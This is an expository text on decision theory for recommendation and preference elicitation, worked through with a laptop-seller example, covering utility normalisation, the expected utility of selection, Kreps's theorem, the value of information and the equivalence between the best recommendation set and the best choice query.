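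Money is also a flawed scale, because it is worth more to some people than to others. Suppose an editor would pay £950 to have x1 instead of x4, while a traveller would pay £95 to have x4 instead of x1. Measured in pounds, the editor's utilities have ten times the range of the traveller's, so if the customer is equally likely to be either, the seller should offer x1. But if the editor earns £100 an hour and the traveller £10, each would work nine and a half hours to get the laptop she prefers. Measured in hours of work, their utilities have the same range, and the seller should offer x2 or x3.

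Measuring utility in money gives more weight to the preferences of the rich, which may be acceptable for a shop that wants to know what customers will pay but probably not for a doctor choosing a treatment. Money works better when one person is unsure of her own tastes, because her income is the same whatever her tastes turn out to be. Even then, an extra £100 may be worth more to her if she turns out to love travelling than if she prefers staying at home with library books.

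### Equalising the spread

Other methods use only the utility functions themselves. Stuart Armstrong studied this approach with Toby Ord, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Will MacAskill for a person uncertain about her own utility function. In *intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory*, he proposes normalising each function separately, then averaging them according to their probabilities. One could give each function equal influence by setting the variance of its utilities across the options to 1. One could instead fix the gap between the best and worst options, the gap between the best option and the average, the gap between the average and the worst, or the average difference between two randomly chosen options.

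For the four laptops, all five methods agree, because the editor and the traveller have the same four utilities in reverse order. Armstrong calls exact symmetry the one clear and easy case. But symmetry in the numbers does not show that the two types care equally, and the agreement is fragile. Suppose the shop starts to stock x4 in three colours, which no buyer cares about. There are now six options, three of them identical in every way that matters. At even odds, the methods lead to these offers:

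| What the method makes equal for both types | Traveller's utilities are multiplied, relative to the editor's, by | Best laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | 1.00 | x2 or x3 |
| Best minus average | 2.03 | x4 |
| Average minus worst | 0.51 | x1 |
| Average difference between two options | 1.03 | x3 |
| Variance | 1.02 | x3 |

With more copies of x4 in the shop, the average laptop suits travellers better and editors worse. The gap between the best laptop and the average shrinks from 0.46 to 0.31 for travellers and grows to 0.63 for editors, so equalising that gap doubles the relative size of the traveller's utilities. Equalising the variance changes the result only slightly, but that is enough for a colour nobody cares about to break a tie. Armstrong calls immunity to such copies cloning indifference. In *intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, he reports that only the best-minus-worst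 method has it, and that this method also has all the other properties he tested. One of these is that reversing all of a function's preferences should reverse its normalised version. A defender of equal variance could treat the three colours as one laptop when calculating the variance. Armstrong accepts that cloning indifference matters less if the options come with weights, but then someone has to choose the weights.

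Armstrong describes the gap between the best option and the average as the utility a person would give up to discover her own utility function if she would otherwise choose at random. For an editor it is 1 − 0.5375 = 0.4625. But a buyer who did not know her type would not need to choose at random, since x2 would give her 0.6 if she were an editor and 0.5 if she were a traveller. Armstrong had long favoured this method, but in *Best utility normalisation method to date?* he says that the random policy is not well defined. With the colours, for example, a random choice among six boxes differs from a random choice among four models.

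The best-minus-worst method depends heavily on which outcomes are on the list. Suppose the seller includes a laptop that nobody makes, with a score of 2 for battery life and 0.5 for speed. The traveller's range grows from 0.95 to 1.95, so the gaps between her normalised utilities for the real laptops shrink by about half. Under this method, the seller should then offer x1 because of a laptop he could never sell. A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that people should not be able to rig the result by adding impossible outcomes, but also saw a possible answer, that a scale chosen before anyone knows what is achievable should not change when they find out. That would rule out renormalising whenever stock runs out, but the seller would still have to decide what belongs on the original list.

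All five methods also give a customer who hardly cares about laptops as much influence as one who cares a great deal. This is reasonable if the seller knows nothing about how much each type cares, but it ignores any evidence the seller has.

### Comparing states of mind directly

Houlding builds a common scale by asking for the missing comparisons. The decision maker considers every pair of an outcome and a state of mind, and gives the best pair utility 1 and the worst pair utility 0. For each state of mind, she then uses standard gambles between these two pairs to place its best and worst outcomes on the scale. These two judgments fix the scale for that state of mind, so the utilities of the other outcomes follow from the utility function she already has for that state.

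His example is a patient choosing between treatments, each with a score t for speed of recovery and s for mildness of side effects, both between 0 and 1. In one state of mind, she cares only about recovery and has utility t. In the other, she cares equally about both and has utility 0.5t + 0.5s. The best pair is a perfect result when she cares only about recovery, and the worst pair is a terrible result in that same state of mind. When she cares about both, she judges a perfect result to be worth 0.7 and a terrible one 0.2. To run from 0.2 to 0.7, the second function must become 0.5 × (0.5t + 0.5s) + 0.2. (Houlding's printed answer, with 0.4 and 0.3 in place of 0.5 and 0.2, puts the terrible result at 0.3.)

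Putting the functions on a common scale can change which treatment she should have. Suppose treatment A gives the fastest recovery and the worst side effects (t = 1, s = 0), treatment B gives a slower recovery and no side effects (t = 0.6, s = 1), and there is a 0.4 probability that she cares only about recovery. With the original functions, B has the higher expected utility, 0.72 compared with 0.70 for A. On the common scale, A has the higher expected utility, 0.67 compared with 0.60 for B, because the choice matters less to her in the state of mind that favours B.

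Unlike extremum equivalence, this method allows for complete reversals of taste and for stronger preferences in some states of mind than in others. But the patient must already be able to compare a perfect result in one state of mind with gambles in another. Houlding admits that if the patient made such comparisons for every outcome, her preferences would again be fully known, and a major reason for using adaptive utility would disappear. Making only two judgments for each state of mind is less demanding, though the judgments are still hypothetical.

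The method is also harder to use when choosing for someone else. A patient can imagine caring about different things, but an editor who has always been an editor has no special knowledge of how much travellers care about batteries. The seller would have to make the comparisons himself, and his answers would reflect his own views about whose satisfaction matters more.

Moral philosophers have a similar dispute about how to act when unsure which moral theory is true. One proposal is to choose the act with the highest expected choice-worthiness, which is the average of its choice-worthiness under each theory, weighted by one's credence in that theory. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) points out that a theory measured in "micro-utils" would count for far more than one measured in "utils", and that theories as different as utilitarianism and deontology may have no common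 scale. Following MacAskill, it recommends averaging only across comparable theories and using another procedure to settle disagreements among the rest. Fallenstein and Stiennon report MacAskill's argument that intuition supports comparisons between theories in many cases, but doubt that it always does.

### What depends on the scale

Some conclusions need no common scale. If one laptop is better than another for every type, it has the higher expected utility on any scale. Some laptops can never be the best offer even though no other laptop beats them for every type. For example, if a laptop scores 0.3 on battery life and 0.7 on speed, either x1 or x2 has a higher average, whatever number multiplies the traveller's utilities. But each of x1 to x4 is the best offer on some scale.

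Strong evidence about the buyer also makes the scale less important. At even odds, the seller should switch from a compromise to x4 once the traveller's utilities are more than 1.125 times their original size. If he is 90% sure that the buyer is an editor, x1 remains the best offer until those utilities are eight times their original size. He can update his probabilities without a common scale if the error rate in his response model does not depend on the size of the utilities.

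Minimax regret does not use probabilities, but its choice still depends on the scale. When the traveller's utilities are multiplied by ten, the maximum regret is 0.95 for x4 and 4 for x3, so minimax regret also switches to x4. E-admissibility and maximality do not depend on the scale, because they apply each utility function separately.

The seller can avoid the problem if he has room to show every type's favourite. Showing x1 and x4 gives editors and travellers as much as any set could, whatever numbers multiply their utilities. If he can show fewer laptops than there are types, the scale can determine which types get what they want. Suppose a third type of buyer records music and cares only about quietness. A new laptop, x5, scores 1 for quietness and 0.05 on the other two features, while the other laptops score 0.05 for quietness. If the three types are equally likely and the seller can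 show only two laptops, the best choice is x5 with either x2 or x3, which has expected utility 0.70, compared with 0.68 for x1 and x4. If he divides the musician's utilities by ten, x1 and x4 become the best pair and the musician gets nothing she likes.

The scale also affects whether a question is worth asking. Suppose the seller can find out for certain which of the two original types the buyer is. If the types are equally likely, then on the original scale he can expect a utility of 1 if he asks and 0.55 if he does not, so the answer is worth 0.45. If he multiplies the traveller's utilities by ten, the answer is worth 5.5 − 5.025 = 0.475. The value hardly changes, because he would offer x4 without asking and only editors gain from the question. If he divides the traveller's utilities by ten, he would offer x1 without asking, and the answer is worth only 0.0475. If the trouble of answering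 lowers the buyer's utility by 0.1, the seller should ask in the first two cases but not in the third.

The cost of asking must also be on the same scale. In his 2002 paper, Boutilier gives each question a cost, which reflects such things as the mental effort of answering it, and treats the question as worthwhile if its value exceeds that cost. Multiplying both types' utilities by ten would not change which laptop is best or which question is most valuable, but it would raise the value of this answer from 0.45 to 4.5. If the question had a cost of 1, it would become worth asking, unless the seller also multiplied the cost by ten.

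## Choosing a set of options to present

A seller who shows a customer two laptops instead of one can leave part of the decision to her, and she knows more about her tastes than he does. Viappiani and Boutilier describe this as passing some of the remaining uncertainty back to the user. They call the options shown a recommendation set, and the set's value depends on which option she will pick.

### The expected utility of selection

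Suppose the seller shows x1 and x3 and the buyer takes the one she prefers. An editor takes x1 and gets a utility of 1, while a traveller takes x3 and gets 0.6. At even odds, the seller can expect a utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. He is averaging over his belief about the buyer, as he did for a single laptop, but now different buyers end up with different laptops. The result is the expected utility of selection, or EUS. For a set S,

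EUS(S) = Σ P(w) × (max over x in S of u(x; w))

or E[max over x in S of u(x)] for short. The seller finds the maximum for each buyer before he averages. If he averaged first and then took the maximum, he would get 0.55, which is the value of choosing between x1 and x3 on her behalf.

Viappiani and Boutilier start from a more general definition, which also covers people who sometimes pick the wrong item:

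EUS(S) = Σ over x in S of P(she picks x) × EU(x, given that she picks x)

If the buyer always picks her favourite, the two formulas agree, because the second only groups the buyers by their choice before averaging. The expected utility of x3 is 0.55 over all buyers but 0.6 over those who pick it from this pair.

Letting an accurate buyer choose is never worse than choosing for her. Take any item y in the set. Whatever the buyer's weights are, her favourite in the set is at least as good for her as y. Averaging over all buyers gives EUS(S) ≥ EU(y). This is true of every item in the set, including the one with the highest expected utility, so

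E[max over x in S of u(x)] ≥ max over x in S of E[u(x)]

The two sides are equal only when a single item is at least as good as the rest of the set for every buyer with positive probability. Let y be the item with the highest expected utility. The utility gap between a buyer's favourite and y is never negative, so the average gap is zero only if the gap is zero for every such buyer. For example, showing x1 beside a laptop that scores 0 on both features is worth 0.525, the same as showing x1 alone. Offering a choice therefore adds no value if the seller already knows the buyer's utility function, or if his uncertainty doesn't affect which item in the set is her favourite.

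### The six pairs of laptops

The seller can make six pairs from his four laptops. At even odds, their values are:

| Pair | Editor gets | Traveller gets | EUS | Better member alone | Gain from letting her choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| x1, x3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| x1, x4 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.525 | 0.475 |
| x2, x3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
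| x2, x4 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| x3, x4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

The best pair to offer is x1 and x4. The worst is x2 and x3, even though these two laptops have the highest individual expected utilities.

This order also holds beyond the case of two extreme types. Suppose the buyer's weight on battery life is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the rest of her weight is on speed. The best single offer is still x2 or x3, at 0.55. The pair x1 and x4 is now worth about 0.76. The pairs worth 0.80 in the table are now worth about 0.67, and those worth 0.75 are worth about 0.64. The pair x2 and x3 is worth 0.575.

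A seller without a prior can compare sets by regret. For each possible buyer, he works out how much less utility the best laptop in the set gives than the best one in the shop. Viappiani and Boutilier call the largest of these shortfalls the setwise maximum regret. It is 0 for x1 and x4, so this pair is again the best. It is 0.4 for x2 and x3, which is slightly better than the 0.5 for x1 and x2, where a traveller has to settle for a utility of 0.5.

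### Why a list of the top few options fails

Many recommender systems score each option separately and show the k options with the highest scores. Viappiani and Boutilier call these "top k" systems and credit Price and Messinger with pointing out that such systems generally produce poor sets. Price and Messinger proposed choosing the set with the highest expected maximum utility instead, which is the same as maximising EUS when people pick accurately.

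The trouble with separate scores is that they leave out the overlap between options. For a pair of laptops, the formula can be rewritten as

EUS({x, y}) = EU(x) + E[max(0, u(y) − u(x))]

The second term is what y adds to a set that already contains x. It counts only the buyers who prefer y, and only the amount by which they prefer it. If the seller already has x2 in the set, x3 adds 0.1 for a traveller and nothing for an editor, or 0.05 on average. If he already has x1, x4 adds 0.95 for a traveller, or 0.475 on average. An editor would hate x4, but this does not lower the average because she will not pick it.

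An option can therefore belong in the best set even if it would be terrible as the only recommendation. Suppose the seller becomes 90% sure that the buyer is an editor. The expected utilities are now 0.905 for x1, 0.59 for x2, 0.51 for x3 and 0.145 for x4. Offering x1 and x2, the two options with the highest expected utilities, is worth 0.95. Replacing x2 with x3 raises this to 0.96, and replacing it with x4 raises it to 1. An editor would choose x1 anyway, so the second option adds value only if the buyer is a traveller. It therefore adds less as the seller becomes surer that the buyer is an editor. At 99%, adding x4 to x1 raises the value of the set by less than 0.01.

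Showing a top-k list, the options with the highest individual expected utilities, amounts to assuming that users cannot tell which option they like. Viappiani and Boutilier show that this list is right for a buyer who picks at random, because the value of a set to her is the average of its members' expected utilities. For her, x2 and x3 together are worth 0.55, and x1 and x4 are worth 0.525.

### Variety across utility functions

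Designers of recommender systems have long tried to make their lists varied, often by choosing products with different features. Viappiani and Boutilier argue for a different kind of variety, in which the options shown suit a wide range of the utility functions the person is likely to have.

For the four laptops, the two approaches lead to the same pair. Laptops x1 and x4 differ most in battery life and speed, which are also the features that buyers disagree about. But suppose the seller also stocks the useless laptop, which no buyer would ever take, and has room to show three. A rule that picks laptops with scores as far apart as possible would add the useless one to x1 and x4, because its scores are further from theirs than those of x2 or x3. Small differences in features can also matter a great deal. A shop in Montreal should probably show both the French-keyboard and English-keyboard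 versions of a laptop, even if they are otherwise identical.

Including options to suit different utility functions is useful only in proportion to how likely each function is and how much the person would gain. If a seller can show only two laptops, one that suits one buyer in a thousand is rarely worth including. And if there are more types of customer than laptops the seller can show, the best set may include a compromise that is nobody's favourite among all the laptops in the shop, as x2 was when the seller could show two laptops to editors, travellers and musicians.

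### Kreps's theorem on preference for flexibility

Economists derived the same formula differently. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, started from a person's choices among sets and worked back to the tastes that could explain them. Economists in this field call a set of options a menu, and their usual example is a diner who books a restaurant months ahead.

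If a diner already knew she would want steak, a restaurant serving steak and salad would be no better for her than one serving only steak. If she strictly prefers the restaurant with both dishes to either restaurant with one, she is acting as if she does not yet know what she will want. Kreps's theorem makes this precise for a finite number of dishes, under three conditions on how she ranks menus. First, she can compare any two menus, and her comparisons are consistent. Second, she likes a menu at least as much as any part of it, which Kreps calls preference for flexibility. Third, if adding a dish to a menu makes no difference to her, adding it still makes no difference after the menu has gained other dishes. For example, if soup adds nothing to a menu of steak and salad, it adds nothing to a menu of steak, salad and fish.

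Kreps proved that any ranking of this kind can be represented by the formula

V(A) = Σ over s of (max over x in A of U(x, s))

Here A is a menu, each s is a taste she might turn out to have, and U(x, s) is the utility of dish x under that taste. She prefers the menu with the higher V. If U(x, s) is the probability of taste s multiplied by the utility of x under it, V is the expected utility of selection.

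The formula satisfies the condition about soup. If soup adds nothing to the sum, then for every taste some other dish on the menu is at least as good as soup. That dish is still there after the restaurant adds fish, so soup still adds nothing. The harder part of the theorem is that these conditions guarantee that the formula exists. As long as the diner's choices among menus meet the conditions, she chooses as if she had listed her possible tastes and thought about their probabilities, even if she has done neither.

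### What choices among menus can show

Under Kreps's formula, we cannot infer from a person's choices of menu how likely she thinks each taste is, because rescaling the utilities can offset a change in the probabilities. This is the same problem of scale that the seller has. Suppose a buyer who does not yet know her type is choosing which shop to visit, and values each shop's stock using the original utilities and an equal chance of being an editor or a traveller. She would rank the shops in the same way if her probability of being an editor were 0.8, the editor's utilities were multiplied by 0.625 and the traveller's were multiplied by 2.5. Every set would keep its original value. For example, the pair x1 and x4 would still be worth 0.8 × 0.625 × 1 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 1 = 1.

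Even the list of possible tastes is uncertain. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, give the example of someone who always prefers a longer menu when there are three possible dishes. Call them salad, steak and soup. She may have three possible tastes, each with a different favourite worth 2 and the other two dishes worth 1. Menus with one, two and three dishes are then worth 4, 5 and 6. Or she may have three tastes with no ties:

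| Taste | Salad | Steak | Soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Menus with one, two and three dishes are now worth 3, 5 and 6. Both explanations give the same ranking of menus, but they share no tastes.

Dekel and colleagues separate such explanations by putting lotteries on the menu. Suppose the diner can have either salad or a coin toss between steak and soup, and the restaurant adds a coin toss between salad and steak. If she has the tastes with ties, the new gamble is never better than the best option she already had. If she has the tastes in the table, the new gamble is worth 1.5 under taste B and the other two options are worth 1, so the longer menu is better. In general, if each possible taste follows expected utility theory, her ranking of menus of lotteries determines the list of tastes. It doesn't determine their probabilities, because rescaling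 the utilities and adjusting the probabilities to compensate leaves every comparison unchanged. Some of the original axioms were too weak, and Dekel, Lipman and colleagues later strengthened them in a corrigendum.

To find the probabilities, an observer needs something whose value does not vary with the person's tastes, and Dekel and colleagues suggest money. If the diner is unsure what she will want to eat but knows how much she will care about the bill, the observer can use her trade-offs between food and money to measure all her tastes on one scale.

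Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, uses news instead. A retailer signs a contract with her supplier before she knows whether demand will be high or low. The two of them can agree to let the quantities she may order depend on a public measure of consumer confidence. In an earlier draft, *Conditional Preference for Flexibility* (2009), she thinks that high demand has probability 2/3 if confidence is high and 1/3 if it is low. Suppose an economist tries to explain her choices of contract with different probabilities. He multiplies the probability of high demand by r and that of low demand by q, and rescales her profits to compensate. His probabilities have to add up to 1 in both cases:

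- High confidence: 2/3 × r + 1/3 × q = 1
- Low confidence: 1/3 × r + 2/3 × q = 1

The only probabilities that solve both equations are r = q = 1. If high demand had probability 2/3 in both cases, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions. The method therefore needs news that changes her beliefs enough. It also assumes that the news changes only how likely each level of demand is, not how much she would earn from a given order at that level.

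*Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice* (Ahn and Sarver, 2013) combines a person's choices between menus with what she later picks from them. If she picks x1 from x1 and x4 on half of her visits, each taste has probability 1/2, and her earlier ranking of menus then determines how large the utilities are under each taste. This works only if she predicts her own tastes correctly, and the paper gives a test for that. If adding an option makes a menu better for her, she must sometimes pick that option, and if she sometimes picks an option for a reason other than breaking a tie, adding it must have made the menu better for her. A diner who books a restaurant because it also serves salad, and then orders steak every time, fails the test.

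Some people can use this to find the common scale that the seller had to assume, but it does not help the seller much, because the laptop buyer already knows her type when she walks in.

### When the formula does not apply

EUS is the right measure only if the person ends up using one item from the set. A listener who plays a whole playlist benefits from every song on it. If a buyer took home both laptops and her utility were the sum of the two laptops' utilities, the pair x2 and x3 would be worth 1.1 and the pair x1 and x4 would be worth 1.05, so the top-k list would be best. Someone who always uses every item and adds up the utilities can satisfy all of Kreps's conditions, so an economist who sees only her choices among menus could mistake her for someone who will use one item but does not know which.

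The formula also fails when items are worth more together. A lens adds nothing to a set that contains only a tent, but adds a lot if the set also contains a camera. This violates Kreps's condition about adding dishes, so no list of possible tastes can explain it. A seller could treat the camera and lens as a single option, but would then have to consider every bundle a customer might want.

A further assumption is that rejected options do not affect how much a person enjoys the one she picks. Ahn and Sarver mention work by Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer on temptation, in which someone who orders the salad is worse off if she had to resist the steak. Such a person may prefer a shorter menu. Dekel and colleagues add that people may avoid large menus because they are harder to analyse.

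### How many options to show

If the buyer always picks accurately and reading costs nothing, adding a laptop can never lower the value of a set, and the seller may as well show her the whole shop. But each laptop takes time to read about. If this costs her c per laptop, on the same scale as her utilities, he should choose the set with the highest value of

EUS(S) − c × (number of items in S)

If the buyer is equally likely to be an editor or a traveller, the best single laptop is worth 0.55 and the best pair is worth 1. The seller should show two laptops if c is below 0.45 and one if it is above. He should never show three, because a third laptop adds nothing to x1 and x4. If the buyer's weights could be anything between the two extremes, a third laptop would help some buyers in the middle, but it would raise the value of the set by only about 0.0007, and almost any effort of reading about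 it would outweigh that gain.

Viappiani and Boutilier prove that the gain from adding a particular item never increases as the set grows. The item helps a buyer only by the amount it beats her favourite in the set, and that favourite never gets worse when other items are added. For example, adding x4 to a set containing only x1 raises the set's value by 0.475, but adding it to a set of x1 and x3 raises the value by only 0.2.

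A change in the cost c can alter which laptops belong in the set as well as how many. Suppose editors, travellers and musicians are equally likely, and the quiet laptop x5 is also in stock. The best single offer is x2 or x3, worth 0.383. The best pair adds x5 and is worth 0.70, and the best set of three is x1, x4 and x5, worth 1. The seller should show one laptop if c is above about 0.317, two if it is between 0.3 and 0.317, and three if it is below 0.3. When he moves from two to three, he should replace the compromise laptop (x2 or x3) with both extremes, x1 and x4.

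Increasing the size of the set until the next increase brings no net gain can stop too early. Suppose there are six equally likely types of customer and four products, each worth 1 to the types it suits and 0 to the others. Product A suits types 1, 3 and 5, B suits 1 and 2, C suits 3 and 4, and D suits 5 and 6. The best single product is A, which suits three types. The best pair suits four, and B, C and D together suit all six. If reading about each product subtracts 0.2 from the value of the set, the best sets of one, two and three have net values of 0.30, 0.27 and 0.40. A seller who compared one product with two would stop at A, when he should show B, C and D instead.

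## The value of a question, and why the best set is also the best question

A seller who can offer a buyer only one laptop can first ask her to compare two. The comparison helps her only if her answer leads him to offer a laptop she likes better than the one he would have offered otherwise.

If she is equally likely to be an editor or a traveller, his best offer without asking is x2 or x3, with an expected utility of 0.55. If she first tells him correctly whether she prefers x1 or x4, he can give her that one, which is her favourite in the shop.

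### Expected value of information

The expected posterior utility of a question, or EPU, is the expected utility of the best offer the seller can make once he knows the answer, averaged over the possible answers:

EPU(q) = Σ P(r) × (max over x of EU(x | r))

Here q is the question, r is an answer, P(r) is how probable the seller thinks that answer is before he asks, and EU(x | r) is the expected utility of x under his posterior after hearing r. The expected value of information, or EVOI, subtracts what he could achieve without asking:

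EVOI(q) = EPU(q) − (max over x of EU(x))

For the question about x1 and x4, EPU is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, and EVOI is 1 − 0.55 = 0.45. The 0.55 is the same for every question he could ask at this point, so the question with the highest EPU also has the highest EVOI. The calculation is myopic because it assumes that he makes his final offer right after the answer. It also ignores the effort of answering.

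Most questions are less informative than this one. Suppose the seller asks whether the buyer owns a tripod, which 70% of editors and 40% of travellers do. The probability of a yes is 0.55. A yes raises the probability that she is an editor to 0.35 / 0.55, or about 0.64, and his best offer is x1, with an expected utility of 0.655. A no lowers the probability to 0.15 / 0.45, or 1/3, and his best offer is x4, with an expected utility of 0.683. The EPU is 0.6675 and the EVOI is 0.1175, about a quarter of the value of asking about x1 and x4.

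*Maximizing Expected Value of Information in Decision Problems* (Cohn, 2016) points out that no question can be worth more than the utility a decision maker expects to lose by choosing without full knowledge. Each buyer's favourite laptop is worth 1 to her and the best uninformed offer is worth 0.55, so the maximum here is 0.45. The question about x1 and x4 reaches this maximum, as does a comparison of any other two of the four laptops, because editors and travellers disagree about every pair.

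### Why free information never has a negative expected value

Owning a tripod is weak evidence about the buyer's type, but the question still has positive value. No question can have negative EVOI if it costs nothing to ask and the seller updates correctly on the answer.

The proof starts from the fact that asking a question does not change the expected utility of any particular laptop, once we average over the answers:

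EU(x) = Σ P(r) × EU(x | r)

For example, x1 has an expected utility of 0.525 before the tripod question, 0.655 after a yes and 0.367 after a no, and 0.55 × 0.655 + 0.45 × 0.367 is 0.525 again. Now let x* be the best offer without asking. Then

EU(x*) = Σ P(r) × EU(x* | r) ≤ Σ P(r) × (max over x of EU(x | r)) = EPU(q)

The inequality holds because the seller can always ignore the answer and offer x*, so the best offer after each answer is at least as good as x*. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to tax policy. A government that can choose the best tax regime for each state will leave its citizens with at least as much total income as one that has to apply a single regime everywhere.

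We can also see from this when a question is worthless. Its value is

EVOI(q) = Σ P(r) × [(max over x of EU(x | r)) − EU(x* | r)]

No term in the sum is negative, so EVOI is zero exactly when x* is still a best offer after every answer the seller might hear. A question that cannot change his choice is therefore worth nothing, even if it changes his beliefs a lot.

The tripod question becomes worthless in this way if four out of five customers are editors. A yes then raises the probability that the buyer is an editor from 0.8 to 0.875, and a no lowers it to 0.67. The seller should offer x1 whenever this probability is above about 0.53, so he will offer it whatever the buyer answers. Asking about x1 and x4 is still worth 0.19, because the seller would change his offer if the buyer named x4.

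The guarantee applies only to averages. At even odds, a traveller who owns a tripod will get x1, which is worth 0.05 to her, when she would have got at least 0.5 if the seller had not asked. He should still ask, because he cannot know in advance that asking will leave her worse off.

I. J. Good published a version of this proof in 1967, and philosophers call the result Good's theorem. As Ahmed and Salow explain, it rests on several assumptions. Gathering the information must not use up money, time or other opportunities. The person must update by Bayes' rule and then choose the option with the highest expected utility. Gathering the information must also not change how well any option would turn out. This last assumption is the most doubtful for questions about preferences, since people may form their preferences while answering. If a question about processors makes a contented traveller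 worry about speed, she may be less happy with every laptop the seller could offer.

Ahmed and Salow also describe a case in which looking seems harmful even though it is free and changes nothing. An unmarked clock has a single hand that can point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. A person who glances at it can judge the direction only to within one place. If the hand points to 53, she learns only that the number is 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so she becomes two-thirds confident that the number is even, and she is wrong. The same thing happens wherever the hand points. Suppose she can pay 60 cents for a bet that wins a dollar if the number is odd, or the same price for a similar bet on even. Before looking, she would buy neither, since each has a 50% chance of winning. After looking, she will buy the one that is certain to lose.

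The proof fails here because the possible pieces of evidence overlap. If the woman knew that her evidence was exactly "52, 53 or 54", she could work out that the hand was at 53, but she cannot learn that much by looking. Some philosophers would describe the case differently, because they think people can always tell what their evidence is. The seller does not have this problem as long as he can tell which answer he heard, because "x1" and "x4" do not overlap.

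### Value of information and entropy

Another approach is to ask whichever question will reduce the seller's uncertainty most on average. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H = −Σ P(w) × log2 P(w)

Entropy, measured in bits, is 1 when the buyer is equally likely to be either of two types, about 0.47 when one type has probability 0.9, and 0 when the seller is certain of the type. A question that cannot change the seller's beliefs does not reduce entropy and has no EVOI, but a question can also reduce entropy a great deal and still have no EVOI.

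Suppose the seller is 90% sure that the buyer is an editor, and thinks she is equally likely to prefer dark or light laptops whichever type she is. He can ask one question, which she will answer correctly. Asking whether she would rather have x1 or x4 has an EVOI of 1 − 0.905 = 0.095. Asking which shade she prefers has an EVOI of 0, because every laptop in the shop is the same grey. Her answer would raise or lower his estimate of her utility for all of them equally, and he would offer x1 regardless. But the question about shade would remove 1 bit of entropy and the question about x1 and x4 only 0.47, so if he chose the question that reduced entropy the most, he would ask about the shade.

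Cohn gives a similar example, in which a program that recommends housing has little information about how its user feels about high altitudes. This may be its greatest uncertainty about her, but if she is looking only at homes in Boston, the program should ask about something else.

The value of a question also depends on which laptops are in stock, but the entropy it removes does not. If the buyer is equally likely to be an editor or a traveller, learning which removes 1 bit whatever is in stock. The answer is worth 0.45 when all four laptops are available. If x1 and x4 sell out, the best remaining offers are x2 for an editor and x3 for a traveller, and the answer is worth only 0.6 − 0.55 = 0.05.

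Entropy is attractive mainly because it is easier to calculate than EVOI. To find the EVOI of a question, the seller must work out his best offer after every possible answer, which can take a long time if he has thousands of products. Entropy requires only the probabilities. It may also suit someone who is gathering information before he knows what decision he will face. But a seller who knows his stock and is about to make an offer has no reason to become certain about preferences that cannot change his offer.

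### The best set to show is also the best question

The seller can use a pair of laptops in two ways. He can let the buyer take one of them, which makes the pair a recommendation set, and its value is its expected utility of selection (EUS). Or he can ask which one she prefers and then offer her any laptop in the shop, which makes the pair a choice query, and its value is its EPU.

*Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2010) showed that a single set can be best for both uses, even though they seem to call for different pairs. A recommendation set should contain laptops that the buyer would be glad to own, while a question should contain laptops whose comparison reveals something useful, even if she would want neither. If the person always picks the option she prefers, a set of k options with the highest EUS is also a choice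 query of size k with the highest EVOI. Their full 2020 paper adds that the EUS and the EPU of this set are equal.

We can follow the proof's few short steps using x2 and x3, the worst pair to recommend when the buyer is equally likely to be an editor or a traveller.

The first step is to show that a set is worth at least as much as a question as it is as a recommendation. When the buyer names an item, the seller can always give her that item, and sometimes he can do better:

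EUS(S) = Σ P(she picks x) × EU(x | she picks x) ≤ Σ P(she picks x) × (max over y of EU(y | she picks x)) = EPU(S)

In the first two sums x runs over the items in S, while y can be anything in the shop. If the seller lets the buyer take x2 or x3, a buyer of either type gets a utility of 0.6. If he only asks which she prefers, an editor says x2 and he can then give her x1, while a traveller says x3 and he can give her x4. So the EUS is 0.6 and the EPU is 1.

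The second step replaces each item in S with the best offer the seller could make after the buyer picks that item. Viappiani and Boutilier call the new set T(S). Here x1 replaces x2 and x4 replaces x3, so T(S) consists of x1 and x4.

The third step is to show that the new set is worth at least as much as a recommendation as the old set was as a question. When the seller uses S as a question, each buyer ends up with one of the replacements, and her answer determines which one. If he shows her all the replacements instead, she can still take that one, or she can take another that she likes better. Let y(w) be the replacement that a buyer with weights w would get by answering the question. Then

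EPU(S) = Σ P(w) × u(y(w); w) ≤ Σ P(w) × (max over y in T(S) of u(y; w)) = EUS(T(S))

This step of the proof requires the buyer to pick accurately, because a buyer who made mistakes might pick a worse option from T(S) than the seller would have picked for her.

Now let S* be a set of k options with the highest EUS, and let S be any other set of that size. Putting the steps together gives

EPU(S) ≤ EUS(T(S)) ≤ EUS(S*) ≤ EPU(S*)

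The middle inequality holds because no set of k options has a higher EUS than S*. If two answers lead to the same offer, T(S) has fewer than k options, but the seller can add others until there are k, and this never lowers the EUS for an accurate buyer. So no choice query of size k has a higher EPU than S*, and since EVOI is EPU minus a constant, none has a higher EVOI either. Applying the third step to S* gives EPU(S*) ≤ EUS(T(S*)) ≤ EUS(S*). The first step gives the opposite inequality, so EPU(S*) = EUS(S*).

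So if the seller asks about S*, he cannot do better than to give the buyer whatever she names. With x1 and x4, he can ask which she prefers and hand it over, or put both on the counter and let her take one.

The proof doesn't require two types of buyer or a utility that is a weighted sum. Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *qEUBO*, prove the same result for general priors and continuously varying options. One of their test problems is to find the settings for a computer animation of fire by repeatedly asking a person which of two animations looks more like fire. They call EUS with accurate answers the "expected utility of the best option", which gives the paper its title.

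### Good questions can be poor recommendations

By the theorem, a best recommendation set is always a best question, but a best question may be a poor recommendation set. For example, the pair x2 and x3 has the highest possible EPU but the lowest EUS of the six pairs. This example has only two types of buyer, though, so every pair reveals the buyer's type and all six are equally good questions.

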